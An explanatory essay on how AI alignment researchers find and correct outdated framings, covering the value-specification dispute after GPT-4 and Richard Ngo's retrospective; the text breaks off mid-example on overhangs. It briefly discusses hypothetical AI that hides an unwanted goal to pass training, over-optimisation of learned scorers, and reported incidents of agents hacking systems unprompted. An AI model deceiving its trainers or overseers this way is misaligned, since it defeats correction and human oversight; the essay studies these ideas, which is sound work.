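# How alignment researchers find and correct outdated framings

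## What a framing is and how it becomes outdated

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems that may become more capable than people. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article on the AI news site Transformer, traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years earlier. For most of the time since, researchers had no generally capable AI to examine, so they reasoned about one from decision theory, moral philosophy and thought experiments. The systems that were eventually built were large neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of human text. Some early ideas fit these networks well, but others describe machines that hardly anyone now expects to build, and researchers disagree about which ideas belong in which group.

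### Framings, claims and predictions

A framing is the set of concepts and assumptions that determines which questions researchers in a field ask and what they accept as an answer. One example is the picture of advanced AI that was common in the 2000s, a machine that maximises an explicit utility function written by its programmers. A utility function gives every possible state of the world a number, higher for better. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) stated this picture explicitly in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from MIRI. They defined an advanced AI's goal system as "a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs", and excluded the reinforcement learning (RL) agents of their day, which learn by trial and error to do more of whatever earns a reward signal. They thought such an agent might hijack its own reward signal and might never become superintelligent.

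They illustrated the danger by asking readers to imagine a "Golem Genie", an all-powerful being that demands a set of moral principles and then enforces them literally for ever. If the principle were that only pleasure matters, the genie would fill the universe with tiny minds that each replay one perfect moment. They also expected that a machine with the goal of minimising human suffering would find a way to kill everyone painlessly.

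Muehlhauser and Helm argued at length, from ethics and neuroscience, for the claim that human values are too complex to write down. Nobody in 2012 could check the prediction that a machine told to maximise pleasure would do something horrible. Both seemed worth stating because of a framing, which is that a programmer must some day write the function a machine will maximise. Under this framing, the urgent question is which function to write, and a better moral theory counts as progress on AI safety. A person can accept the claim about complexity and still reject the framing because they think no programmer will ever write such a function.

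"Hand-written" is a slight simplification, because researchers also discussed whether machines could learn values instead. In the 2012 *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard pointed out that people are good at learning what others value if they stay close to them for long enough, and thought it reasonable to expect the same of more intelligent machines. Muehlhauser replied that their views might not differ much, since one proposal of the time already had a first AI learn human values and extrapolate them. But in that proposal, the first AI learned values in order to construct a utility function for the next machine, which would still be a maximiser.

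A framing also determines what counts as part of a field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety research. They argue that this definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work.

### Three ways a framing dates

Some framings are outdated because a premise was false. Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie had a property they called literalness, meaning that it recognised only precise specifications, and they expected a real machine to pursue its goals with the same lack of common sense. People now routinely give language models vague instructions and mostly get what they meant. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, told Transformer for *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that training on human text produces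 something that "understands human values fairly innately now". There has been a long dispute over value specification, the problem of giving a machine an explicit function that ranks outcomes as humans would. The main disagreement is over whether the early writers needed the premise that a machine would fail to understand what people want, or only that it would fail to care.

Other premises are still true, but only of a kind of machine that developers no longer expect to build. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in AI, debated whether anyone could get an AI to understand human values. According to Transformer, the question looked so hard because RL in simulated environments was then the dominant method. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and those games contained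 no human values for it to learn. That is still true of AlphaGo Zero, but it stopped being the central worry when developers began training AI on human text. A framing that becomes outdated in this way can also become relevant again. Developers now put language models through a good deal of RL after training them on text, which has revived the old questions about what a machine learns from rewards.

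A distinction can also become outdated when it no longer separates the cases it is applied to. Alignment researchers long divided work on AI into alignment research, which makes systems safer, and capabilities research, which makes them more powerful, and they hoped to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that this distinction "lost most of its meaning". One of his examples is WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. Some researchers joined it to help with alignment, because a model that can look things up might be more honest, but as Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. Both labels fit the project, so neither helps anyone decide whether to work on it. Experiments can expose a false premise, but they are much less help with an outdated distinction, because no observation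 contradicts it.

### Nearsighted work and path dependence

Some of this was foreseeable. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people are nearsighted with respect to time: the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is or how best to tackle it. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might then find that the main danger was not AI, or not that part of AI, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. She could not be blamed for not knowing this in advance, but working so early had exposed her to bad luck. In a survey of 174 experts at the time, the median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Because that seemed decades away, Ord found it "quite plausible" that specific research done immediately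 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

The tenth is an illustration, and Ord did not derive it from a model. Ord also did not advise people to wait. Early labour can be worth more than late labour if it changes a movement's course, improves people's skills or recruits others. Ord added, with less confidence, that some research has to start early because each step depends on the one before. In the later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord holds that the evidence is too thin to pin down when AI will transform the world. If so, nobody can be sure how much time remains for later work.

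If the field follows Ord's advice to grow first, new recruits will learn the current framing. This leads to path dependence, in which an early choice persists because people have built later work, training and funding on it, whether or not it still fits.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imagined undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI), finds the web forums and chooses a career accordingly. The student ends up building language models at a technology company and spending evenings on research papers from the same forums. Far more people now take this route. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, grew roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Newcomers who learn the field from a mentor also learn which questions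 the mentor thinks are worth asking.

Funding and personal connections both influence which ideas are favoured. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to powerful AI, according to Transformer, a site it mainly funds. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has criticised the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what goes on inside a neural network. He calls it "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. These influences don't make the favoured ideas wrong, and a field with few funders might correct itself quickly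 if those funders changed their minds.

Vocabulary can also carry a framing, though less noticeably. "Reward" suggests something that a machine wants, but in the mathematics of RL it is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the machine. It is unclear how much harm such words do. In the discussion of *Dreams of AI Alignment*, an essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner on the danger of suggestive names, one commenter agreed that the terms mislead people who never examine them, but thought that they "aren't that bad" for anyone with enough technical practice. If the commenter is right, the field's many newcomers are the most likely to be misled.

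### Why failed predictions seldom kill a framing

One might expect events to do the correcting. A framing leads people to make predictions, the predictions fail, and people drop the framing. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the size of the correction. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose a researcher assigns 80% to a framing and 20% to its only rival, so the odds are 4 to 1. The researcher then observes something that had a 10% probability under the framing and 60% under the rival, a likelihood ratio of one sixth. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 4 to 6, so the framing's probability falls from 80% to 40%.

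If the framing's defenders add an assumption that raises the observation's probability under the framing from 0.1 to 0.5, the likelihood ratio becomes five sixths and the odds become 10 to 3. Belief in the framing then falls only to about 77%, because the added assumption removes nearly all of the observation's weight as evidence against it.

Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments and background conditions. When the prediction fails, something in the group is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed", as Duhem put it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). The same problem arises in alignment. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told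 Transformer in early 2026 that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman. Anyone attached to an older, more pessimistic picture can add that assumption, and the good behaviour of existing models is then only weak evidence against that picture.

Keeping a theory after one of its predictions fails may be perfectly reasonable. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, contrasts two rescues of Newton's theory of gravity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, Le Verrier used the same reasoning to propose another planet, Vulcan, and believed in it until he died. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit. Gershman argues that a person with good grounds for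 a theory is right to blame the supporting assumptions first, and can do so without bias or stubbornness.

However, an added assumption protects a framing less if it seemed unlikely beforehand, which the example above did not show. Say the observation has a probability of 0.9 if the added assumption is true and 0.1 if it is not. The figure of 0.5 is then fair only for someone who already gave the assumption an even chance. Someone who would have given it 5% must use 0.14, and their belief in the framing falls to 48%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the defenders thought before the result came in, which people don't remember reliably.

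Whether rival theories predicted the result matters even more. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, the philosopher Dorling (1982) worked through a case from the nineteenth century, when the moon turned out to be speeding up in a way that Newtonian calculations did not explain. Dorling supposed that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory a 90% probability and gave 60% to the assumption that tidal friction and similar effects were too weak to matter. After the bad result, the theory drops only to 89.7%, while the assumption drops to 0.3%. The starting numbers are guesses at how astronomers would have bet, but the conclusion survives quite large changes to them because almost none of Newton's serious rivals had predicted the speeding-up either. Dorling contrasts this with Marx, who forecast falling living standards for workers under capitalism when nearly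 every competing theory was compatible with a rise. In the example with the 80% prior, if the rival's 0.6 is cut to 0.1, the failed prediction leaves the 80% unchanged. Critics who want to dislodge a framing therefore need an alternative that predicted what happened.

### Five practices, and how to tell whether they work

Alignment researchers have tried five practices that could catch an outdated framing. Some write retrospectives, which are public accounts of what a person or a field believed and where it was wrong. Others record predictions and score them later, so there is a record of what people thought before they knew the answer. Some map a disagreement to find its cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views design and run a study together, so that each side has accepted the assumptions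 before seeing the result. The most recent practice is to test a conceptual claim with an experiment on current models.

Any of these can produce a good document without changing anyone's mind. The clearest sign of a change is a retraction by a named person who held the view. Garriga-Alonso comes close to this. After leaving an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, he wrote that alignment is "much easier than expected", since researchers can fail many times and recover.

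A change in a stated probability does not identify the belief behind it. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. Taking midpoints, the odds fell about twelvefold. The publication Transformer reports that Dalrymple found current models more aligned than he had anticipated, which may help explain the change.

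Research effort can also shift, as it did when Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work in late 2025. Such a shift is harder to fake than an opinion but easier to misread, because people also follow jobs and money. Transformer reports that two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, explained their colleagues' turn *towards* interpretability this way: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

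Finally, a term can drop out of use. "Friendly AI", which in 2012 meant a machine with a stable and desirable utility function, is now rare. This is the weakest of the four marks, because a word can stay in use after its meaning changes. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, "alignment" began as a name for the hard technical problem of building an AI that people could safely trust not to act against them. People in AI safety now use the word in several senses, and counting how often they write it would not reveal the change.

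## Rereading old arguments after GPT-4: the dispute over value specification

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people soon began to argue about whether it had refuted part of the case for pessimism about alignment. The model mostly did what its users meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, whereas much of the early literature had featured genies and enchanted brooms that followed instructions with disastrous results. That autumn, Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) reexamined what three people from MIRI (Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger) had claimed. Barnett concluded that one part of the problem had turned out easier than they had said, and that they should now think alignment somewhat easier too. All three replied in the comments that he had misunderstood them.

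People usually write retrospectives about their own beliefs. Barnett instead examined other people's by comparing their old texts with GPT-4, a system they had not foreseen. Anyone can do this without their cooperation, but the result depends on agreement about what the texts meant.

### The old texts

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined that your mother is trapped in a burning building and you have a genie. You wish for her to be farther from the centre of the building, and the genie throws her out of it. You wanted her alive and unburned, but each correction to the wish leaves out something else you care about. This idea is called the complexity of value. Yudkowsky stated it in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Because a brain is finite, some finite message would capture every judgement you would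 make, but it would not be short.

In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and blamed the flood on an objective that left out most of what Mickey cared about. He divided the researchers' work into designing a process that learns the right objective and making sure that the machinery doing the maximising is correctly connected to it.

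Soares's 2016 paper *The Value Learning Problem* contains evidence for both sides. Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", which suggests that finding the objective was itself hard. But he warned in the abstract that a machine could be intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them.

The title of Bensinger's essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* is easy to misread. Barnett pointed out that the genie cares a great deal about the utility function its programmers gave it, and pursues that function exactly, but doesn't care what they meant. It may become clever enough to understand their intentions perfectly, but by then it is already pursuing the flawed function. Bensinger largely accepted this reading. He added that he wrote the essay before he worked at MIRI, and that some of it now looked false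 or confusing to him, including the suggestion that anyone could give an AI a hand-written utility function.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett's case has four steps:

1. MIRI's researchers thought it would be hard to specify an explicit function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. They thought it would also be hard to make an AI care about maximising that function.
2. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and will do so when asked.
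3. GPT-4, or a successor that also handles images and other media, can therefore serve as an adequate version of the function.
4. So specifying values was easier than MIRI's researchers had said, and they should revise their view of alignment in that direction.

The argument depends on the difference between understanding human values and specifying them. An AI that merely understood them might lie about them or stay silent, so nobody could use it to score outcomes. GPT-4 gives its judgments openly, and a developer can use them to train another system. Barnett was not saying that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand people, and in a notice at the top of his post he asked readers to remember this if nothing else. He also did not say that GPT-4 cares about human welfare or that specification was completely solved. He thought there was no strong evidence yet about how difficult it would be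 to make an AI care.

Barnett also suspected that the mistake came from MIRI's researchers expecting machines to master language only just before they surpassed people at everything, too late for the skill to help with alignment. When someone wrote in 2010 that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", Yudkowsky replied "Well said." Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at general science, and he called this an update to some of their models of AI. Yudkowsky likewise wrote that they "did not expect GPT-4 to happen".

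This is the clearest admission of a failed expectation in the exchange, but the expectation was about when a capability would arrive. Bensinger was baffled that anyone took the admission as evidence about alignment. Someone can expect language ability to arrive late without expecting it to solve much when it does.

### The replies

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting anything into a machine's preferences, and that it was harder still when the thing to be put there was large and intricate. He compared GPT-4's grasp of ethics to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of the machine if anyone could build one, but improving them is no reason to hope that anyone can. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was rebutting a cruder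 view than the one Barnett held.

Bensinger expected preferences to be much harder to instil than beliefs because reality "bites back" against false beliefs. An AI that is wrong about chemistry will make bad predictions, which training will correct, but an AI that places no value on human welfare can predict just as well as one that does. He imagined developers who want a machine to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Training might instead produce one that wants to calculate digits of pi, but has worked out that making diamonds for now is the best way to achieve that. It would behave just like a machine that wanted diamonds, so training would not correct it.

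One commenter thought this got machine learning wrong, because developers choose what training penalises. If half of the examples test for decent behaviour, training penalises bad preferences as much as false beliefs. That seems right about behaviour that developers can observe and score, but it doesn't help much with the diamond-maker, which would pass every such test. Bensinger added that nobody can penalise an AI for destroying the world after it has done so.

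Soares objected to Barnett's standard of success. He wrote that the hard part was always to single out concepts that remain good when something very powerful optimises for them, not to know that you should call an ambulance when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Another commenter pointed to a small-scale version of the problem. Developers already use language models to score other models' answers during training, and if they optimise too hard for the score, the answers turn into gibberish. Barnett replied that the old essays had set no such standard, since the genie in the burning building fails by any ordinary person's standards. Yudkowsky had also written elsewhere that he was asking only for an AI that would reliably not kill everyone, not for perfection.

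The alignment researcher John Wentworth tried to restate MIRI's position with a thought experiment. He imagined a computer with unlimited computing power that predicts text by simulating the physics of enormous numbers of possible universes and keeping those that match its data. It would answer moral questions much as a person would, so it would pass Barnett's test. But it would contain only particles and forces, with no concept of human values that a programmer could locate and make into its goal. Wentworth concluded that good answers reveal almost nothing about the hard part of the problem, which concerns a system's internals. He granted that research on the internals of real networks is at least the right type of evidence, though he thought MIRI would give it little weight because MIRI expects AI to change greatly as it becomes more capable.

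### Does a language model make the target smaller?

One participant suspected that a real disagreement lay behind the dispute about history. If describing human values takes a very long message, an AI is unlikely to end up with them by chance. But a programmer can now write short code that queries GPT about what is good, so perhaps a short message is now enough. Barnett called this a reasonably accurate account of his side.

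The obvious objection is that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers is also short. Bensinger asked what problem consulting an AI solves when people could already consult a person. His critics reasonably replied that a person on the phone is slow and lacks the context, while a language model can judge millions of cases during training and might even be part of the system whose decisions it judges.

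A different commenter set the history aside and argued that what matters is how hard human values are to point to *compared with other goals*, for a system that already has a detailed model of the world, rather than the length of the message. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its chance of being the one the system learns. If human values need 30 bits and some unwanted goal needs 20, the unwanted goal is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times more likely. A better model of the world might reduce the two figures to 15 and 5, but the unwanted goal would still be about a thousand times more likely. On this view, a system can get much better at representing human values without becoming more likely to adopt them.

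GPT-4 also does not refute the claim that human values are complex. Yudkowsky had traced those values to the genome, and one reader estimated that GPT-4 is about a thousand times larger than the genome, so it had room for them. Bensinger noted that GPT-4 has learned many complicated things, so its learning human values does little to show they are simple. Barnett later said he cared more that developers now had a representation of human values they could use, and that simplicity had not been his main point.

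Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked Barnett whether he was proposing to have a language model rate outcomes, train a more capable agent on the ratings, and assume a solution to the problem of making the agent care. Barnett said yes, with some caveats, and gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working. He took a solution to mean that the agent would keep its objectives in situations unlike its training. Kokotajlo replied that this sounded like "basically the whole alignment problem".

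### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter on the thread concluded that the two sides meant different things by "human values." Barnett and most of the other participants meant what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations. MIRI meant something closer to what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for much longer. GPT-4 can report human values in the first sense, as can an ordinary person. To find them in the second sense, it would need to come up with new moral ideas, and the commenter thought that was about as hard as inventing new science and far beyond GPT-4.

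A 2008 passage by Yudkowsky supports this diagnosis, though it also helps Barnett. He called the real problem of friendly AI "one of communication", which sounds very much like specification. But he added that no training data could fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good", because the future will contain cases nobody has imagined.

Barnett accepted that the full problem, as Yudkowsky conceived it, involved the more demanding sense, but replied that Yudkowsky had advised against attempting it first. Yudkowsky had recommended building a limited AI for particular tasks, and had written that it would still be difficult to describe "cure cancer" to it in a way that ruled out dead patients and other side effects. Barnett thought GPT-4 was substantial progress on this smaller problem. This is his strongest reply, because it compares GPT-4 with something MIRI proposed to build. It also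 avoids the question of what humanity would want after long reflection, on which GPT-4 provides hardly any evidence.

### What the rereading settled

The texts show that MIRI's researchers did not think a superintelligence would fail to understand people, so GPT-4 did not refute them on this point. In a 2017 technical agenda, they stated that building a system smart enough to work out the intended goals would not be sufficient. But the claim that they worried only about making an AI care about those goals is also hard to sustain, because Soares had put the design of a value learning process alongside the problem of connecting it to the machine. According to Bensinger, MIRI adopted "value specification" in 2014 as a name for whatever would remain of alignment once people could get an AI to reliably maximise something simple like diamond. He called this a "smallish but nontrivial part" of the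 problem. Barnett was therefore right that value specification was a separate part, but he may have treated it as a larger part than MIRI did.

It is much less clear whether GPT-4 solved any of that part, because nobody had defined it precisely. Barnett couldn't find a clear definition from MIRI, so he relied on a short entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed. Bensinger couldn't tell whether the entry's phrase "pinpointing valuable outcomes" to an advanced agent meant pinpointing them in the agent's beliefs or in its goals. He admitted that MIRI's use of the term had been "needlessly confusing".

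Another, more specific Arbital page described a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value, according to which having one "probably solves the whole problem". The page also reported that, as of 2017, no formal proposal for even an indirect version had survived criticism. Barnett took this as proof that MIRI wanted something like what GPT-4 provides. The page does show that MIRI considered such a function important and out of reach, but a language model's evaluation of an outcome described in a few sentences falls far short of that function.

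The audit also can't show how surprised MIRI's researchers should have been. Suppose that in 2016 a pessimist about alignment thought it 80% likely that the first AI with fluent language would also answer moral questions sensibly, while an optimist thought it 90% likely. Someone 80% confident in the pessimist's view should lower that confidence only to about 78% after seeing GPT-4 answer such questions sensibly. If the pessimist's estimate had been 20%, the same person's confidence should drop to about 47%. Nobody wrote down an estimate, and the story about a broom doesn't provide one. Either side can therefore choose the background assumptions that suit it, which is an instance of the Duhem problem.

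Memories of past views are a poor substitute for written records. Soares recalled that in late 2021 or early 2022 some people from OpenAI, or perhaps Anthropic, suggested testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions. He remembered predicting that the models would find these no harder than other questions. If he remembered correctly, he deserves credit, but the prediction was private and came after GPT-3. He also estimated that aiming an AI at anything at all was at least 80% of the alignment problem, and thought he was "probably on the record about this somewhere". Yudkowsky wished that someone had archived all of his old conversations so that he could search them for the distinction between prediction and preference.

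Barnett and Yudkowsky have both added to their texts since people first argued about them. Barnett added a paragraph clarifying the thesis of his 2023 post after the main replies had appeared, though he maintained that the original version made essentially the same point. In 2024 Yudkowsky put a note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have difficulty understanding human values. He wrote that the example was not about an AI at all. One reader, who had always taken the essay as a parable about AI, found this implausible. Either way, Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim that Barnett had explicitly said he was not making.

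Both sides tried to replace the argument about the past with a prediction. Barnett asked for an example of moral reflection that people can do but AI models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. He also offered to bet that models would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it invents something like coherent extrapolated volition. He expected the models of the next few years to fail. But he called the test only tangentially relevant and warned that even a model that passed might be no use for alignment, so the result probably would not have changed his mind much.

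Vojta Kovarik, who agreed with MIRI about the history, made the most useful suggestion because people can check it, unlike the meaning of a 2007 essay. Kovarik thought that language models already care about people's preferences, and that the open question is whether powerful ones would do so robustly. He would change his mind if developers could make models that users cannot trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters to catch the attempts.

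### The argument since then

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot choose what an AI ends up wanting, because they grow it through training instead of designing it piece by piece. Their main comparison is to natural selection, which shaped people to pass on their genes, yet people use birth control. MIRI had already drawn this comparison in the 2017 agenda, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that the distinction between understanding and caring was not added later. This version of the argument assumes nothing about how hard values are to specify, so GPT-4's good answers barely weaken it.

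The best answer to this argument also appeared in the comments on Barnett's post: natural selection had no aim, whereas developers decide which behaviour to reinforce and can correct the results as they go. One commenter doubted that predicting human preferences and fulfilling them are so separate, arguing that GPT-4 is useful because it does both at once and that children seem to acquire morals partly by learning to predict how other people will react. Another asked how anyone could know that a model merely predicts what people want, and what they would expect to observe if it cared. Garriga-Alonso's 2026 remark that models understand human values "fairly innately" follows the same line of thought, but Yudkowsky and Soares could accept it and still ask what a model will do with that understanding once it is powerful enough to ignore its developers.

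## A participant's history of the field: Richard Ngo's 2026 retrospective

Unlike Barnett, who judged MIRI from the outside using other people's texts, Richard Ngo took part in much of what he describes. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. In August 2026 he began *What just happened?*, a history of the past decade of alignment research, on LessWrong, the web forum where alignment researchers hold many of their debates. Ngo planned five posts. The first covers the field's early years and its pursuit of prestigious allies, and the second covers how alignment researchers helped build the most capable models. He planned to use the other three to discuss recruitment from mainstream machine learning, the fear of criticising AI companies, and the ways the same mistakes could happen again.

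Ngo argues that the field set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities and mostly did the reverse. He calls this "pessimization", a tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goal. He is less concerned with whether AI will go well than with whether people who do this should be trusted with power. His posts therefore combine a history of ideas with an accusation, and a reader can accept much of the history while doubting the accusation.

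### Alignment research and capabilities research

WebGPT, the browsing project that fed into ChatGPT, is one of Ngo's examples of work that was both alignment and capabilities research. The larger example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Around 2018, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for supervising AI on work too difficult for people to check directly, and all three saw RLHF as a first step towards this. Ngo writes that the next step more or less never happened. Instead, OpenAI produced InstructGPT, DeepMind produced a chatbot called Sparrow, and Anthropic produced the predecessor of Claude.

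Ngo has decent evidence that RLHF made these models much more useful. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said of Sparrow, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo replies that the larger model in OpenAI's comparison had already received that sort of training. Another researcher, Beth Barnes, noted that the comparison probably favors InstructGPT, because OpenAI had trained it to please the people doing the rating. Ngo finds this plausible but doesn't think it changes much.

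Anthropic's first paper described an effort to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. There was no such assistant to align, so the researchers had to build one first.

Ngo traces the trouble to the way people justified their work. MIRI's researchers had paid little attention to whether a project helped alignment more than capabilities. That question became central when effective altruists, who try to do good by estimating the consequences of their choices, became influential in the field. To answer it, a researcher has to say what would have happened without the project, and can easily invent an answer that makes the project look good. The same project could count as alignment or capabilities research depending on the story its supporters told.

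It was also foreseeable that alignment and capabilities research would be hard to separate. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argued earlier that whatever untangles an AI's workings enough for people to aim it will also make it more capable, and that the first big gains in capability will probably come before people can aim it. This is a problem for Ngo too. He now works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, and considers it the only part of alignment research that is reliably good to promote. One commenter asked him for an example of an insight from agent foundations that would help alignment but not capabilities. Ngo has intuitions about why such theory favours alignment, but he admitted that the argument has a deep gap he would have to bridge.

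Ngo proposes judging research by whether it aims at deep scientific understanding and whether the people doing it have integrity, rather than drawing a new distinction to replace the old one. This may be wiser than asking whether a project is "alignment", but it is no easier to check.

### Prosaic AGI as a forecast and as a strategy

In November 2016 Christiano published an essay about "prosaic AGI", artificial general intelligence built without any fundamentally new understanding of how intelligence works. In a tenth-anniversary rereading, *Prosaic AI alignment*, Morgan S (2026) calls the essay a foundational text whose original arguments people may have forgotten. Christiano argued that prosaic AGI was conceivable, that nobody would know how to align it, and that building it might teach researchers nothing that made alignment easier. He concluded that the field should prioritize this case.

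Ngo separates a prediction from a research strategy. He thinks the prediction has come true, since developers are now much closer to AGI and have not needed a new theory of intelligence. In *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly says that the LessWrong community's biggest mistake about AI was to expect the revolution too late and to overestimate how many new ideas it would need. It mostly needed more computing power and data. But calling something "conceivable" is a weak prediction. Leike and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, bet more heavily on scale. Ngo says they were right about the direction but expected AGI to have arrived by now.

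The strategy is a different matter, because how people build an AI does not determine how they should align it. Christiano contrasted work on prosaic AGI with trying to understand intelligence much more deeply, which he associated with MIRI. Ngo points out that this leaves out the possibility that developers might build AGI without understanding it, but researchers might still need a deep theory to align it. The name "prosaic AI alignment" made this easy to overlook, because it can mean either aligning prosaic AI or aligning AI by prosaic methods.

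Ngo also thinks that Christiano's successful predictions gave OpenAI, where he worked, undeserved credit. People took them as support for the company's whole approach, and Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from that period. Ngo adds that he did no better himself. The inference was bad because someone who simply wanted to build the most capable model would also have predicted that scaling would work. The likelihood ratio between Christiano's strategy and plain racing was therefore close to one, so by Bayes' rule the success of scaling barely favored either over the other.

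Some readers think events have vindicated the strategy as well. One commented that the Amodei and Christiano worldview had held up better than anybody else's predictions, and that technical safety work had become surprisingly good. Ngo found the second claim bizarre, given a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked systems on their own. The commenter agreed that the incidents showed a problem, but listed several mathematical theories of learning and agency as work that seemed real. Ngo replied that nobody had promoted these as prosaic alignment and at least two were agent foundations.

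Better evidence for the strategy comes from how current models behave. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), first written for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (evhub) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but says he remains very worried about future ones. Neither assessment settles the dispute with Ngo, which is mainly about whether the methods will still work on much more capable systems.

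In the most interesting defence, *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Halberstadt (2026) doesn't expect the methods to carry over to a superintelligence that has repeatedly improved itself. But an AI that developers had aligned only by such methods proved the Riemann hypothesis without doing much harm. Halberstadt therefore hopes to keep models trustworthy just long enough for one of them to solve alignment. One difficulty is that nobody knows how to check a solution to alignment line by line, as a computer can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Halberstadt partly anticipates this by asking today's theorists to break alignment down into concrete mathematical questions that they could later give to a model.

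### Speeding up now to avoid a jump later

An overhang is unused potential for faster progress, such as chips that nobody has yet bought for training AI. If developers suddenly exploit it, capabilities might jump before anyone is ready. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed this possibility in 2008 as background to their debate about AI. According to Ngo, people in the field later used it to argue for speeding up, on the grounds that using up the overhang early, while models are weak, would slow progress when it is dangerous. Christiano, for example, wrote that he would much rather training a transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because spending would then have less room to rise sharply.

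An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Each step of progress is a tenfold increase in effective computing power, and the dangerous stretch runs from the sixth step to the eighth. The growing supply of chips provides half a step a year. Developers can also gain one extra step at any time by spending more on existing chips.

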